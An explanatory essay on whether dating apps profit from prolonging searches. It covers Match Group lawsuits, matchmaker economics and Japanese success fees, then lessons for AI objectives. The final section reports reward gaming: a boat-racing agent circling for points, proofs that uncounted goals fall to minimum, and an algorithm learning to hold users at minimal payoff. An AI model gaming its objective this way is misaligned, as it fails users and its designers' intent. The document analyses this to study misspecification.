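In a proposed class action brought on June 30, 2026, Joseph Caetano alleges that Match.com presents certain people as especially compatible without making clear beforehand that contacting them may cost extra. These people appear in Highlights, a feature that shows members up to three selected profiles a day. Members can respond only by dismissing a profile or sending a super like. Match.com sells super likes in packages and includes a limited number in some subscriptions. According to Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says*, the site's phrase for these matches is "most compatible".

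Caetano bought a Platinum subscription and says he believed it would let him contact other members without paying more. He wants to represent everyone who has paid for a Match.com subscription since June 2023. Match.com describes Highlights as a paid add-on, according to Subscription Insider's *Match.com Faces Proposed Class Action Over Paid Add-Ons* (2026), which also reports that the court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

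If Caetano is right, the sale was misleading. He would have no such complaint if the site had clearly explained the extra cost, but the best matches would still cost extra.

Charging for contact can help users. If every message to a popular woman costs money, she gets fewer of them and knows that the senders are serious, which eases the congestion that CoupLink tried to relieve with a cap. One plaintiff who sued Match Group in 2024 had paid $3.99 each for several roses on Hinge. At that price, he presumably thought harder about whom to contact than someone with unlimited free likes would.

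Selling access gives a company a reason to make the free or ordinary feed worse. Suppose Sam is Mia's best candidate this week. If the company shows him only in the paid section, she has to buy a super like or do without him, and the company has made her ordinary recommendations worse in order to sell better ones. If he also appears in her ordinary feed that week, she can like him for free, so she loses nothing and a super like buys her only speed or attention.

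Volunteers could help test whether a dating app reserves promising people for its paid section. They see both that section and the ordinary feed, so the test wouldn't need the company's help. An auditor would ask them to note who appeared in the paid section and whether the same people appeared in the ordinary feed over the following weeks. The result would be hard to interpret if the promising people were also the most popular, since an app might limit how often it shows popular people for other reasons. Still, this audit is much more practical than counting the suitable people an app never showed.

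### The lawsuit over addictive design

Oksayan v. Match Group is the lawsuit that comes closest to accusing a company of degrading its recommendations. Six people who had paid for Tinder, Hinge or The League filed it in a federal court in California on February 14, 2024. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses Match Group of designing the apps to be addictive while advertising them as a way to find a relationship and leave.

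The plaintiffs argue that the company gains from compulsive use because it depends on payments from users. They compare some of the apps' features to gambling. They say that users never know which swipe will bring a reward, that notifications draw people back throughout the day, and that the apps favour those who keep using them. When people run out of free likes, which the plaintiffs say happens after 100 a day on Tinder and eight on Hinge, the app offers them a subscription with unlimited likes. The plaintiffs call this limit an "artificial bottleneck" and argue that the people who pay to remove it are those who can't stop.

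Limits on free likes help sell subscriptions, but people may pay to get past them because they are keen to find a partner. A limit also makes users choose more carefully, and Hinge's low limit may reduce the number of likes that nobody has time to answer. The same feature can therefore earn money and improve matching, so it is weak evidence of a plan to do harm.

The plaintiffs cite an eHarmony survey, in which 90% of singles believed they were "addicted" to dating apps, as evidence that addiction is common. eHarmony competes with Match Group, and people who say they are addicted to an app often mean only that they use it a lot. The plaintiffs also cite data from Badoo, another competitor, on 5,000 young adults in the UK, where men spent 85 minutes a day on dating apps and women 79. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, time spent on the apps can't show whether these people enjoyed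 using them.

The plaintiffs allege that Match Group uses a "secret algorithm" to encourage compulsive use and makes psychological rewards "elusive on purpose". If the rewards are matches, the plaintiffs are alleging suppression. But the surveys, the usage figures and the company's letters to investors contain nothing about which people the algorithm moved down anyone's list. The plaintiffs wanted money back and suggested several changes, such as warnings about compulsive use and an end to unlimited plans, but none of these changes would have altered whom the apps recommend.

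A victory for the plaintiffs might not have shown whether dating apps hold back good partners either. An app can be very hard to put down and still show people the best partners it can find, while a dull app that nobody uses for more than five minutes a day could hold good partners back.

Top Class Actions' *Oksayan, et al. v. MatchGroup Inc* (2024) reports that Match Group called the claims "preposterous", saying that countless people had met through its apps and then deleted them. Those cases would show that the apps work for some people, but a different ranking might still have let those people meet sooner.

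No court ruled on the merits of the addictive design lawsuit against Match Group. The company pointed out that its users had accepted terms of service requiring arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge and jury. A magistrate judge agreed on December 5, 2024 (Whitford, 2024, *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*), and the court put the case on hold. It closed the case a year later (MLex, 2025, *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling*). Tinder had made the same argument in the age-pricing case and lost, which helps explain why users in that case won a large settlement while those in the addictive design case received nothing in court.

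Arbitration also made it less likely that the public would learn how the algorithms work. A lawsuit that goes ahead can force a company to hand over internal emails and test results, some of which become public at trial, whereas arbitration is usually private.

The evidence that companies degrade recommendations to prolong people's searches is weak. The most useful parts, OkCupid's false compatibility scores and Tinder's former revenue objective, come from the companies themselves, and neither shows that anyone stayed single for longer.

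Regulators are better placed than users or academics to find out whether a dating platform's objective conflicts with its users' goals, because they can demand internal records and aren't bound by users' arbitration agreements. The FTC learned how many subscriptions followed fraudulent messages because the company had counted them. Dating companies also compare versions of a ranking before they choose one, and the test records may include matches, conversations and income under each version. If a company had repeatedly kept the version that earned more and produced fewer conversations, those records would be far stronger evidence than anything the plaintiffs in Oksayan cited about the apps' design.

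## Whether competition and different payment terms bring the interests together

A company that profits from long searches might still match people quickly if disappointed customers could switch to a rival, or if customers paid for results instead of time. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and Japanese marriage agencies have long charged clients a fee when they get engaged.

### When a matchmaker chooses weaker technology

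In *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) study when a matchmaker would offer a less effective service than it could. They find that when customers value the service highly, a company with more power over its prices is less likely to invest in its service, even though it can charge for improvements.

Suppose a matchmaker has 100 customers. Better technology would let it add $3 to each monthly fee, bringing in $300 more, but 20 customers would find a partner and leave a month sooner. If the matchmaker makes $30 a month from each customer, losing them early costs it $600, so it keeps the old technology. If competition has cut its margin to $5, the early exits cost only $100, and it upgrades.

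Competition doesn't always align a platform's interests with its users'. A matchmaking service is more useful when more people use it (a network effect), so companies have a reason to keep people in the pool by matching them less precisely. Patient customers also weaken competition. INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* explains that people in a hurry will pay for a service that works quickly, while people who are happy to wait stay with a cheaper, less effective one. Many dating app users mainly want fun or haven't decided what they want, so they probably count as patient.

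The article also includes a rare account of a company acting on this motive. A senior executive in the recruiting industry told the authors that his firm's technology placed clients faster than its sales team could replace them, so the firm experimented with less effective technology. This is one unnamed person's story about a different industry, and the authors say they aren't accusing matchmaking firms of deliberately providing poor technology.

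### How much users could lose

Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, measure the damage a self-interested site could do. They borrow the price of anarchy, a concept from game theory, and define it as

price of anarchy = users' total benefit when the site serves itself / their highest possible total benefit

for the worst possible mix of users. A value of 1 would mean that users lose nothing.

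Each user in the model gets a benefit u between 0, for a useless introduction, and 1, for a perfect partner. Users at either extreme never come back, because they have given up or are happily paired. In the main example, the chance that a user returns is u × (1 − u), which is highest when u is 0.5, so a site that wants as many returning users as possible would like to give everyone a benefit of 0.5.

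Abeliuk and colleagues prove that users in this example always keep at least 18% of the highest possible benefit, no matter how many users there are. Actual losses could be much smaller than 82%, since 18% is only the minimum. This guarantee depends on the assumed formula for who returns.

The researchers then add rival sites. A user who wants to date again returns to the same site with probability u and otherwise tries a rival. A user who leaves has some chance of coming back in each later period. The table uses their formula to show the benefit to each user that is best for the site.

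| Chance per period that a user comes back from a rival | Site's preferred benefit per user |
|---|---|
| No rivals | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.90 |

Competition helps a great deal if disappointed users leave for good, but very little if they soon return, as they might in a market with only two or three large apps. The model also assumes that users are more likely to switch when their introductions were worse, but someone who blames bad luck has no reason to switch.

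To see how real people respond, Abeliuk and colleagues ran a game in which slot machines stood in for partners. Each game had six players and 13 machines. One algorithm assigned machines to half the players to maximize their total winnings. The other assigned machines to the remaining players to maximize requests for a new machine, learning from their earlier choices. In each of ten rounds, players could keep their machine, ask for another, or quit and take six cents for every round left.

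The self-interested algorithm got at least 50% more requests for new machines. Players with the other algorithm won up to twice as much, and random assignment would also have paid players more than the self-interested algorithm did. When good machines were rare, the self-interested algorithm's players won on average exactly the six cents they would have got by not playing. The algorithm was not given this figure, but it learned from players' choices how little they could win and still keep requesting new machines.

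Its players were also about as likely to quit as the others, so a company that watched only for people quitting out of discouragement would have missed the harm. However, both algorithms had each machine's average payout in advance, whereas dating companies can't predict nearly as well who will suit whom.

The experiment didn't test competition between matchmakers. Abeliuk and colleagues present the benefit of competition alongside the experiment in the published version's abstract, but in the 2019 version that result comes from the model and a computer simulation.

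### Competition when one company owns many apps

A user who gives up on Tinder and subscribes to Hinge is still Match Group's customer. Michigan Public reports that the company has systematically bought rivals, including Hinge in 2018, and that it denies harming competition. Bumble, its largest independent rival, doesn't seem to be forcing prices down. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the price of Bumble's most basic subscription has tripled since 2016, although its features may also have changed.

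Starting a dating site is easy enough that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes thousands worldwide, with many more launching every year. Attracting enough people is harder, because nobody wants to join an empty app. Caillaud and Jullien, in *Chicken and Egg Competing Matchmakers*, show that one company can capture the whole market and make a profit when matchmakers charge only for registration and each customer joins at most one. Daters can use several apps at once, so this case is more extreme than the real market.

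Splitting users among more companies can also make it harder for them to find partners. Kambayashi and Kodama surveyed Japanese marriage agencies for their *Report on the 2017 Survey of the Marriage Information Service Industry* (2018). They estimate that among agencies that match members using data, one with 100 members has about 22 leave to marry each year, while one with 200 has about 53, more than twice as many. Traditional matchmakers showed no such advantage from size. Few agencies answered the survey, so these estimates are rough.

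Competition can also make sorting worse. *Competing Matchmaking* (Damiano and Li, 2013) studies matchmakers that use prices to separate people into different pools, much as Wittbrodt's platform does with its two plans. It shows that price competition can let too many people into the high-quality pool, making the total value of all pairings lower than under a monopoly.

IBJ, the marriage agency company whose records Otani studied, lets matchmakers compete without dividing their clients into small pools. About 4,700 agencies share its database of roughly 106,000 members, according to IBJ's *Marriage Hunting Service*. A client who is unhappy with one agency can move to another and still meet the same people, so the agencies have to compete on how well they serve clients. They all still depend on IBJ for the database.

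### Paying once instead of every month

Wu and Padmanabhan recommend that matchmakers charge a commission when they succeed. Where that isn't practical, they suggest a large upfront fee covering a longer period, because a company that already has the money loses less when a customer leaves early.

*Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares a monthly subscription with a single payment that covers the whole search. Suppose finding a partner today is worth $1,000 to Mia, she has about a 10% chance of finding one each month, and the value falls by about 10% a month as she loses patience. If the company can't change how quickly she finds someone and extra months cost it nothing, the paper's formulas give these results.

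| | Monthly subscription | Single payment |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price | $50 a month | $500 |
| When she stops if she has found nobody | After 7 months | Never |
| Chance that she finds a partner | 50% | 100% |
| Company's average income | $250 | $500 |
| Mia's average gain after paying | $125 | $0 |

With a subscription, Mia cancels once another month no longer seems worth $50. After a single payment, continuing costs her nothing, so she keeps looking until she finds someone. The 100% assumes an endless supply of candidates. The company earns twice as much with the single payment, but it charges Mia everything the search is worth to her. Customers who value a partner more than she does would keep some of the gain.

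Cui and Hamilton prove that a single payment also produces more income and more couples under broader conditions, as long as running costs are low and more people lose patience than find a partner. They also prove that a subscription always earns at least 37% as much as a single payment. They think this minimum helps explain why subscriptions are so common, since subscriptions are much easier to run.

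The difference matters more if the company can choose whom to show first. In one of their examples, half the candidates are hopeless and half are promising, and a customer who would value a partner at $1,000 expects candidates of average promise. A subscription company earns an average of $816 from her if it shows the hopeless half first, but only $500 if it shows the promising half first. Her chance of eventually finding someone is 63% either way, so the extra $316 comes entirely from delaying her. A single payment would earn the company $632 and give it no reason to delay.

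This example assumes that the customer never becomes suspicious and keeps paying through a long run of hopeless introductions because she still expects the next one to be average. On the Japanese platform that Kishimoto and colleagues studied, users with few matches were much more likely to leave, so a real company would take a large risk by starting with its worst candidates.

Paying in advance creates a different problem. Cui and Hamilton point out that a company already paid in full has no direct reason to keep working. Selective Search, an expensive American matchmaker, promises a set number of introductions over a set period. Clients can check the number, but the company could meet its quota with people who don't suit them.

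Cancellation rights can help. Gifu Prefecture (2025) explains in a consumer notice that Japanese clients get a cooling-off period if a matchmaking contract lasts more than two months and costs at least ¥50,000, and can cancel later for a fee. The prefecture also describes a woman whose agency charged her tens of thousands of yen extra each time she wanted to meet someone above its "normal" rank. A large upfront fee evidently doesn't stop a company from charging extra for its best introductions.

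The table compares the main ways of paying.

| Customers or advertisers pay | What the company gains or loses from speed | What it gains or loses from better-suited couples | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | Loses later fees, but fewer people give up | Gains reputation, loses repeat customers | The company delays good introductions |
| Once, in advance | Saves the cost of further service | Gains reputation | The company does little after it has the money |
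| On success | Gets its fee sooner | Gains reputation, but no larger fee | Couples hide their success, or the company hurries them |
| For advertising | Loses later viewing | Gains reputation, loses repeat viewers | The company makes browsing hard to stop |

None of these terms directly rewards a company when couples stay together. Gieselmann's argument that apps can't charge what a partner is worth also applies to large one-time payments, because few people would pay $500 to an app they had never tried.

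### Japanese agencies that charge for an engagement

IBJ's own marriage agencies charge each person ¥200,000 (about $1,300 at 150 yen to the dollar) for a successful marriage, so IBJ collects ¥400,000 when both partners belong to them. Kambayashi and Kodama's survey shows how much a success is worth to Japanese agencies more generally.

| Average reported by agencies, 2017 | Time as a member | Total paid | Paid per month |
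|---|---|---|---|
| Men who left to marry | 12.2 months | ¥355,000 | ¥29,000 |
| Men who left for other reasons | 15.1 months | ¥202,000 | ¥13,000 |
| Women who left to marry | 12.2 months | ¥333,000 | ¥27,000 |
| Women who left for other reasons | 13.6 months | ¥176,000 | ¥13,000 |

A man who marries brings these agencies ¥153,000 more than one who gives up, and does so about three months sooner. On a dating app, the payments stop in both cases. Some of the difference may arise because people who marry had chosen more expensive plans, but the agencies still have a financial reason to want engagements.

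That reason has become weaker. In a similar survey in 2009, men who left to marry had paid ¥263,000 more than other men who left. Kambayashi and Kodama see a shift towards monthly fees and report that the share of agencies with a success fee fell from over 90% to 77%. But 18% of the agencies in the 2017 survey didn't say whether they had a success fee, and 94% of the rest had one, so success fees may be as common as before but make up less of what clients pay. The surveys also differ in that the 2009 one covered whole companies and the 2017 one covered individual offices.

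Most agencies combine a success fee with charges that grow with the length of the search. About 70% of those surveyed charge monthly fees, typically around ¥8,500. Toracon, an agency in IBJ's network, also sells additional introductions for ¥5,500 each, up to three a month. A client who bought all three every month for a year would spend ¥198,000, almost as much as IBJ's success fee. An agency with enough clients like this would have much less reason to end their searches quickly.

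#### Proving that a couple exists

A company that charges for success has to find out when a couple succeeds, and the couple can save money by not telling it. Under Toracon's rules, clients owe a penalty equal to the success fee if they quit and are later found to have fulfilled the conditions for success with someone they met there. This penalty is too small to deter a couple who care only about money. If their success fees total ¥400,000 and they have a 30% chance of being caught, hiding the engagement costs them ¥120,000 on average. The penalty would have to be more than three times the fee to make reporting it cheaper.

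Many couples will pay anyway, out of honesty or gratitude, and an agency's counsellor often knows how the relationship is going. An app has no counsellor, and its users are accustomed to swapping phone numbers and leaving the app.

Companies can also pay customers for proof that they married. ZIGExN, which runs a Japanese website for comparing marriage agencies, offers eligible clients up to ¥60,000 for reporting a marriage. Such a reward would solve an app's measurement problem for some couples, but it would use up much of a small success fee and might attract false claims.

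Cui and Hamilton suggest that matchmakers work with governments, which hold marriage records. Some public matchmaking services already collect this information. In the Japanese city of Nihonmatsu, local matchmakers known as "marriage helpers" use a city form to report a couple's names, how they met and the date they registered or will register their marriage. Marriage records are hard to fake, but they leave out couples who live together without marrying, and many users wouldn't want a dating company to check theirs.

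#### Hurrying couples along

An agency that is paid when a couple get engaged gains nothing if they take longer to decide, and it may lose the fee if they discover in that time that they don't suit each other. Suppose 30 couples are ready to get engaged, but 10 of them would break up if they dated for another six months. At ¥400,000 a couple, the agency collects ¥12 million if they all get engaged now and ¥8 million if they wait. Some of those who broke up would later get engaged to someone else and pay the fee then, but the agency would have to find them another partner first.

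Toracon allows three months in principle, and six at most, from the start of dating to a successful match. IBJ also encourages quick decisions. In a published analysis of about 20,000 people, as summarized in Washinmura's *Decision Time Limit Revealed by Matchmaking Data of 20,000 People* (2026), IBJ puts the peak for deciding to marry at about 120 days of dating and warns that waiting longer lowers the chance of success. The data cover only members who married, so they can't show whether slower couples would have done better by hurrying, or whether the quick marriages were happy.

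A deadline can still help clients. Someone who wants children soon may welcome a rule that stops a half-interested partner from wasting a year of their time. An agency could reduce the temptation to rush people by collecting part of its fee after the couple's first anniversary, but it would have to keep track of them longer.

A public service doesn't need to make a profit, but it may also want people to marry quickly. According to Wozny (2025), the Japanese government has increasingly invested in "marriage support" to address population decline. Only 2% of children in Japan are born to unmarried mothers. A government that wants more births therefore has a reason to judge the service by the number of weddings and pay little attention to how well the couples suit each other.

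### Why success rates are hard to compare

IBJ reports a "marriage rate" of 54% for its IBJ Members agencies, meaning that 54% of the people who left in a given period left to marry. The rate excludes everyone still searching, and it depends on who officially leaves. If 54 people leave to marry and 46 leave for other reasons, the rate is 54%. If 20 of those 46 pause their membership instead, the rate rises to 68%, although nobody else has found a partner. Pauses are common, with about 22% of members in Kambayashi and Kodama's survey taking a break.

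Some of the successes may have little to do with the agency. At agencies that match people by data, half of the members who married or got engaged did so with someone the agency hadn't introduced, compared with 16% at traditional matchmakers.

The largest problem is that agencies and apps have different customers. Gunma Prefecture (2025) describes how someone joined a large agency that accepts only single adults with steady jobs and requires proof of identity, single status, education and income. An adviser at IBJ says its clients all want to marry and are willing to pay a significant fee. The fee also puts off people who aren't serious.

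Suppose people who want to marry have a 40% chance of marrying within a year on either service, and everyone else has a 5% chance. If all of an agency's clients want to marry but only 20% of an app's users do, the agency's success rate will be 40% and the app's 12%, even though both match people equally well. Selection can also work against agencies. IBJ's adviser says more clients now arrive after failing to find a partner on dating apps, and these people may be harder to match than the average app user.

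We therefore can't tell from the Japanese figures how many more couples success fees produce. To find out, an agency could randomly offer applicants either a monthly fee or a success fee, give both groups access to the same pool of people, and follow them for several years, including those who quit. It would also need to count the couples who later separated, because an agency paid by success fee could get more engagements simply by hurrying people into them.

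## What the case teaches about specifying AI objectives

A marriage agency that charges for engagements may hurry couples because it is paid for the part of its work that it can prove. Economists studied this problem in ordinary jobs long before dating apps existed, and AI researchers have since applied similar reasoning to the objectives they give their systems.

### When a reward covers only part of the job

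Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker has limited attention, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Teachers paid by their students' test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what the tests cover. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can badly disrupt the homeowners' lives. A builder who rushed for the bonus might skimp on details that the homeowner can't specify in a contract.

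Suppose a dating company has ten engineers. Some work on getting more matches to talk, which the company can count, and the rest work on getting more conversations to lead to relationships, which it can't. With no engineers on the first task, users have 100,000 conversations a month, and each engineer assigned to it adds 10,000. With none on the second task, 1% of conversations lead to a relationship, and each engineer assigned to it adds 0.2 percentage points.

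| Engineers on conversations | Engineers on what follows | Conversations per month | Share that lead to a relationship | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100,000 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 130,000 | 2.4% | 3,120 |
| 6 | 4 | 160,000 | 1.8% | 2,880 |
| 10 | 0 | 200,000 | 1.0% | 2,000 |

The company does best with about three of its ten engineers working on conversations. If it pays a bonus for each extra conversation, all ten will work on them. The company will then record 54% more conversations, while relationships, which nobody counts, will fall by 36%.

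A ranking algorithm involves the same kind of trade-off, but over places at the top of the list instead of engineers' time. A company can't solve the problem by giving its algorithm the equivalent of a fixed wage, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. An algorithm does nothing without an objective, so the company has to choose one. Under the same theory, a reward for conversations would help with both conversations and good dates if work on conversations made good dates easier to arrange.

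Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, and nobody could list everything that might go wrong. Objectives have similar gaps. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system circled, hitting targets, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such mistakes "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Courts and shared customs help fill the gaps in a contract between people, but a ranking algorithm has no equivalent.

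Papers on specifying AI objectives mostly consider designers who want the right outcome but fail to describe it fully. On a dating app, the company writes the objective and users experience the results, so the company may also leave something out because including it would cost money.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that if a system optimizing an incomplete objective settles down, everything the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. The proof assumes that people care about several things, that the objective counts only some of them, and that all of them compete for a limited resource such as users' attention. The system can't settle while anything uncounted is above its minimum, because it can still give up a little of that to get a little more of something that counts.

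In one of their examples, a content platform has four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community wellbeing. The squares of its scores on these goals can't add up to more than 100. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that counted only revenue and engagement quality would raise those scores to about 7.1 each, but the other two would fall to zero and the total to about 14.

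The harm may not appear at first. In the example with ten engineers, moving the first three to conversations increases relationships, but later moves reduce them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend revising the objective regularly. They prove that this can keep making people better off if each new objective counts what matters most at the time and the system doesn't change things too quickly between revisions. They also suggest preventing the system from changing anything its objective doesn't count. Both remedies require someone to track the aims the objective leaves out, and a company that has never recorded relationships won't notice a decline in them.

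### Asking users what they want and whether they got it

A company can start measuring an aim missing from its data by asking users about it. Video platforms have done this on a large scale. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that the Chinese company Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond, so the company gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, data on clicks and watch time would outweigh so few answers. The researchers therefore gave the answers their own set of parameters in the ranking model, and measures of satisfaction improved in live tests.

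Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a similar change to Facebook's short videos. Meta asked people how well a video matched their interests. Of the videos that its earlier rules identified as a good match, only 48.3% matched people's interests. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.8%.

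People seem to give more useful answers about a particular item than about their tastes in general. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, a person's guess about a specific film predicted their later rating better than all the site's other signals combined, and summaries of earlier guesses couldn't replace it. Daters' descriptions of an ideal partner predicted little about whom they liked, so an app might learn more by asking Mia whether she would like to meet Tom. That is harder to predict than a film rating, though, because she hasn't met him and he may not like her.

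Most MovieLens users ignored the prompts. A research platform for news recommendations had very low participation in its weekly surveys, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025). The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual items. Some participants had found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because almost anything can seem "worth your time".

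A more serious problem is that a company can choose the question whose answers best serve its own interests. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three questions on a social media platform. One asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts, and their answers raised the accuracy of predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. The other two asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched their interests, and neither improved the predictions significantly. Bakhshi and colleagues see intent to return as a sign of value to users, which is plausible for videos. On a dating app, Mia might answer "very unlikely" about the man she hopes to leave the app with, and an algorithm trained on her answer would move him down her list.

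The video platforms adopted surveys when satisfaction and retention rose together. Meta, for example, reports that every use of its survey model improved retention, which it calls a "tier 0" metric. These results don't show what a company would do if the two conflicted, as they may when people find a partner and leave a dating app. A dating company would need to ask people when they join what they came for, ask again occasionally in case their answer has changed, and judge its ranking separately for people who want a partner and people who want to have fun.

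### Recording why people leave

An algorithm that maximizes retention treats Mia's departure with Tom as a failure. If the company recorded why users leave, it could count a departure in the algorithm's favour when the user found a partner and against it when the user gave up.

An exit survey may mislead if people who found a partner are more likely to answer it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people who leave have found a partner. If half of them answer but only 10% of the others do, the company gets 20 happy answers and 6 unhappy ones, and it may conclude that 77% of exits were successes. Both Meta and Bakhshi et al. correct for this kind of gap by giving more weight to answers from people who resemble those who didn't respond. But a happy couple can leave the same records as two people who gave up, so a dating company would do better to follow up a random sample of silent leavers and pay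 them to answer.

The timing of the question also matters, because a company has the most to gain from changing people's minds just as they are leaving. Asking for their reasons then can easily lead into a discount offer or another screen to click through. Asking after the account has closed would avoid this, although fewer people would reply.

### Choosing a proxy close to the goal and checking it

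Some proxies are closer to the goal than others. Hinge's question about whether two people met is a closer proxy for a relationship than Tinder's Sparks. YouTube adopted a closer proxy in 2012, when it stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

Adding the real goal to the objective may not help if the objective still rewards the steps towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this with a system that passes through an intermediate step on its way to a valuable goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to wait a long time before it can receive another reward. If the designers also reward the intermediate step, even at a twentieth of the goal's value, the system can collect the most reward by staying at that step forever.

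Suppose a dating algorithm got 100 points when Mia left the platform with a partner and 5 points for every week in which she had a good conversation. After 20 weeks of good conversations, it would have as many points as if she had left with a partner, and it could keep earning more while she stayed. A safer objective would reward a conversation only for how much it raised her chance of finding a partner. If conversations with Ben never led to a date, the algorithm would then get no points for them.

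To estimate that value, the company has to compare conversations with later outcomes, and repeat the comparison in case the link between them weakens, as it could with Sparks. Job recommendations pose a similar problem, since the applicant has to want the job and the employer has to want the applicant. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two field experiments that tested ways of ranking jobs by both preferences and the chance of being hired. The researchers used the results of the first experiment to design new algorithms for the second. A dating company could revise its proxy in the same way.

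Outcomes close to users' goals are hard to train on because they are rare and slow to arrive. If few users form a couple in a given month, an algorithm trained only on couples would have little data, and a mistake might take a year to show up. Reports of second dates might be a reasonable compromise.

### Keeping revenue out of the ranking score

Tinder says its algorithms maximize only Sparks, but that statement covers only one of several places where revenue can influence a ranking. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a measure. The table adds dating examples to their framework.

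| Level | How the company uses the measure | Example on a dating app |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets targets for a team or the whole business | A quarterly revenue target |
| Team goal | Compares users who have new features with users who don't, typically over 6 to 12 months | The extra income from a year's changes |
| Launch decision | Tests a change, typically for one or two weeks, before keeping it | Income under two versions of a ranking |
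| Ranking score | Decides which profiles appear first | The chance that a user buys a super like |

Even when a ranking score excludes revenue, managers still select for revenue if they launch whichever version earns the most. Optimizing for engagement can have the same effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large Chinese video platform whose income depends on how much people use it. Total engagement is its central business measure, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement also serves revenue.

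Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A dating company could therefore make one team responsible for sales and judge the ranking team only by what happens to users. It could also set its launch rule in advance, such as keeping any change that leads to more second dates unless it costs more than a fixed share of revenue. The evidence that these steps would produce more couples is thin, since Tinder changed many other things along with its objective. The launch rule would at least show how much revenue the company was willing to give up.

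### Running long experiments with a comparison group

A short test can lead a platform to choose the wrong version of its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues give two examples from social media. Facebook removed several measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users, which let in more clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

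Many published tests are still short. Bakhshi and colleagues ran theirs for 14 days, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which corrects biases in measures of satisfaction with short videos, reports a seven-day test. Two weeks is long enough to see whether people watch more videos, but too short to see whether Mia finds a partner.

Long experiments on dating apps have a problem that video platforms mostly avoid, because users who succeed leave. Suppose a new ranking helps many users leave as couples within three months. A larger share of those who remain will be hard to match, so the average remaining user may look less satisfied than under the old ranking. The company therefore has to follow everyone it assigned to each version, including those who left. It also has to compare whole cities, as the American app in Houston did, because users affect one another.

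Even a long experiment may fail to detect a real benefit. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that most ranking changes have too small an effect on overall satisfaction to measure, and that only the largest companies have enough users to detect the effects. A dating company would probably learn more by counting dates and couples than by asking people how satisfied they are.

### Letting outsiders test the system

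Researchers can sometimes change a ranking without the company's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the posts that 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as rankings that favoured constructive posts, favoured politically diverse posts or added news.

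On average, the alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. People spent about 0.4 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.3 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. A company testing these rankings might have looked first at time spent, while the outsiders could choose the outcomes they thought important. Choosing the outcomes in advance and publishing them all also makes it harder to report only the flattering ones.

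This method would work poorly on dating apps. The extension reordered the top 30 to 50 items that a platform had already sent to the user's desktop computer. People mostly use dating apps on phones, and an outsider can't reorder candidates that the company never sends. Changing Mia's list also affects the men who would have appeared on it. Outsiders would therefore need access to the company's own testing system, and a company that grants access can refuse awkward questions or withdraw it. Regulators are in a stronger position because they can demand records.

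### Paying for results

Paying for results changes the company's incentives directly, so it could work even if nobody outside the company understood the algorithm. But it rewards only the results in the contract. Success fees can make a marriage agency hurry couples, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder would rush the job for the same reason. In their model, the case for rewarding any task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure.

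Paying for results therefore suits work whose quality the customer can check. A business could pay for each software bug an AI system fixes if good tests showed that the fix worked and broke nothing else. Paying for each customer complaint that a chatbot "resolves" would be riskier, since the operator might count complaints from customers who gave up. Where important results are hard to check, a flat fee may do less harm because it doesn't pay the operator to neglect them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that rules can partly replace rewards. For instance, a client could forbid an agency to set a deadline for getting engaged.

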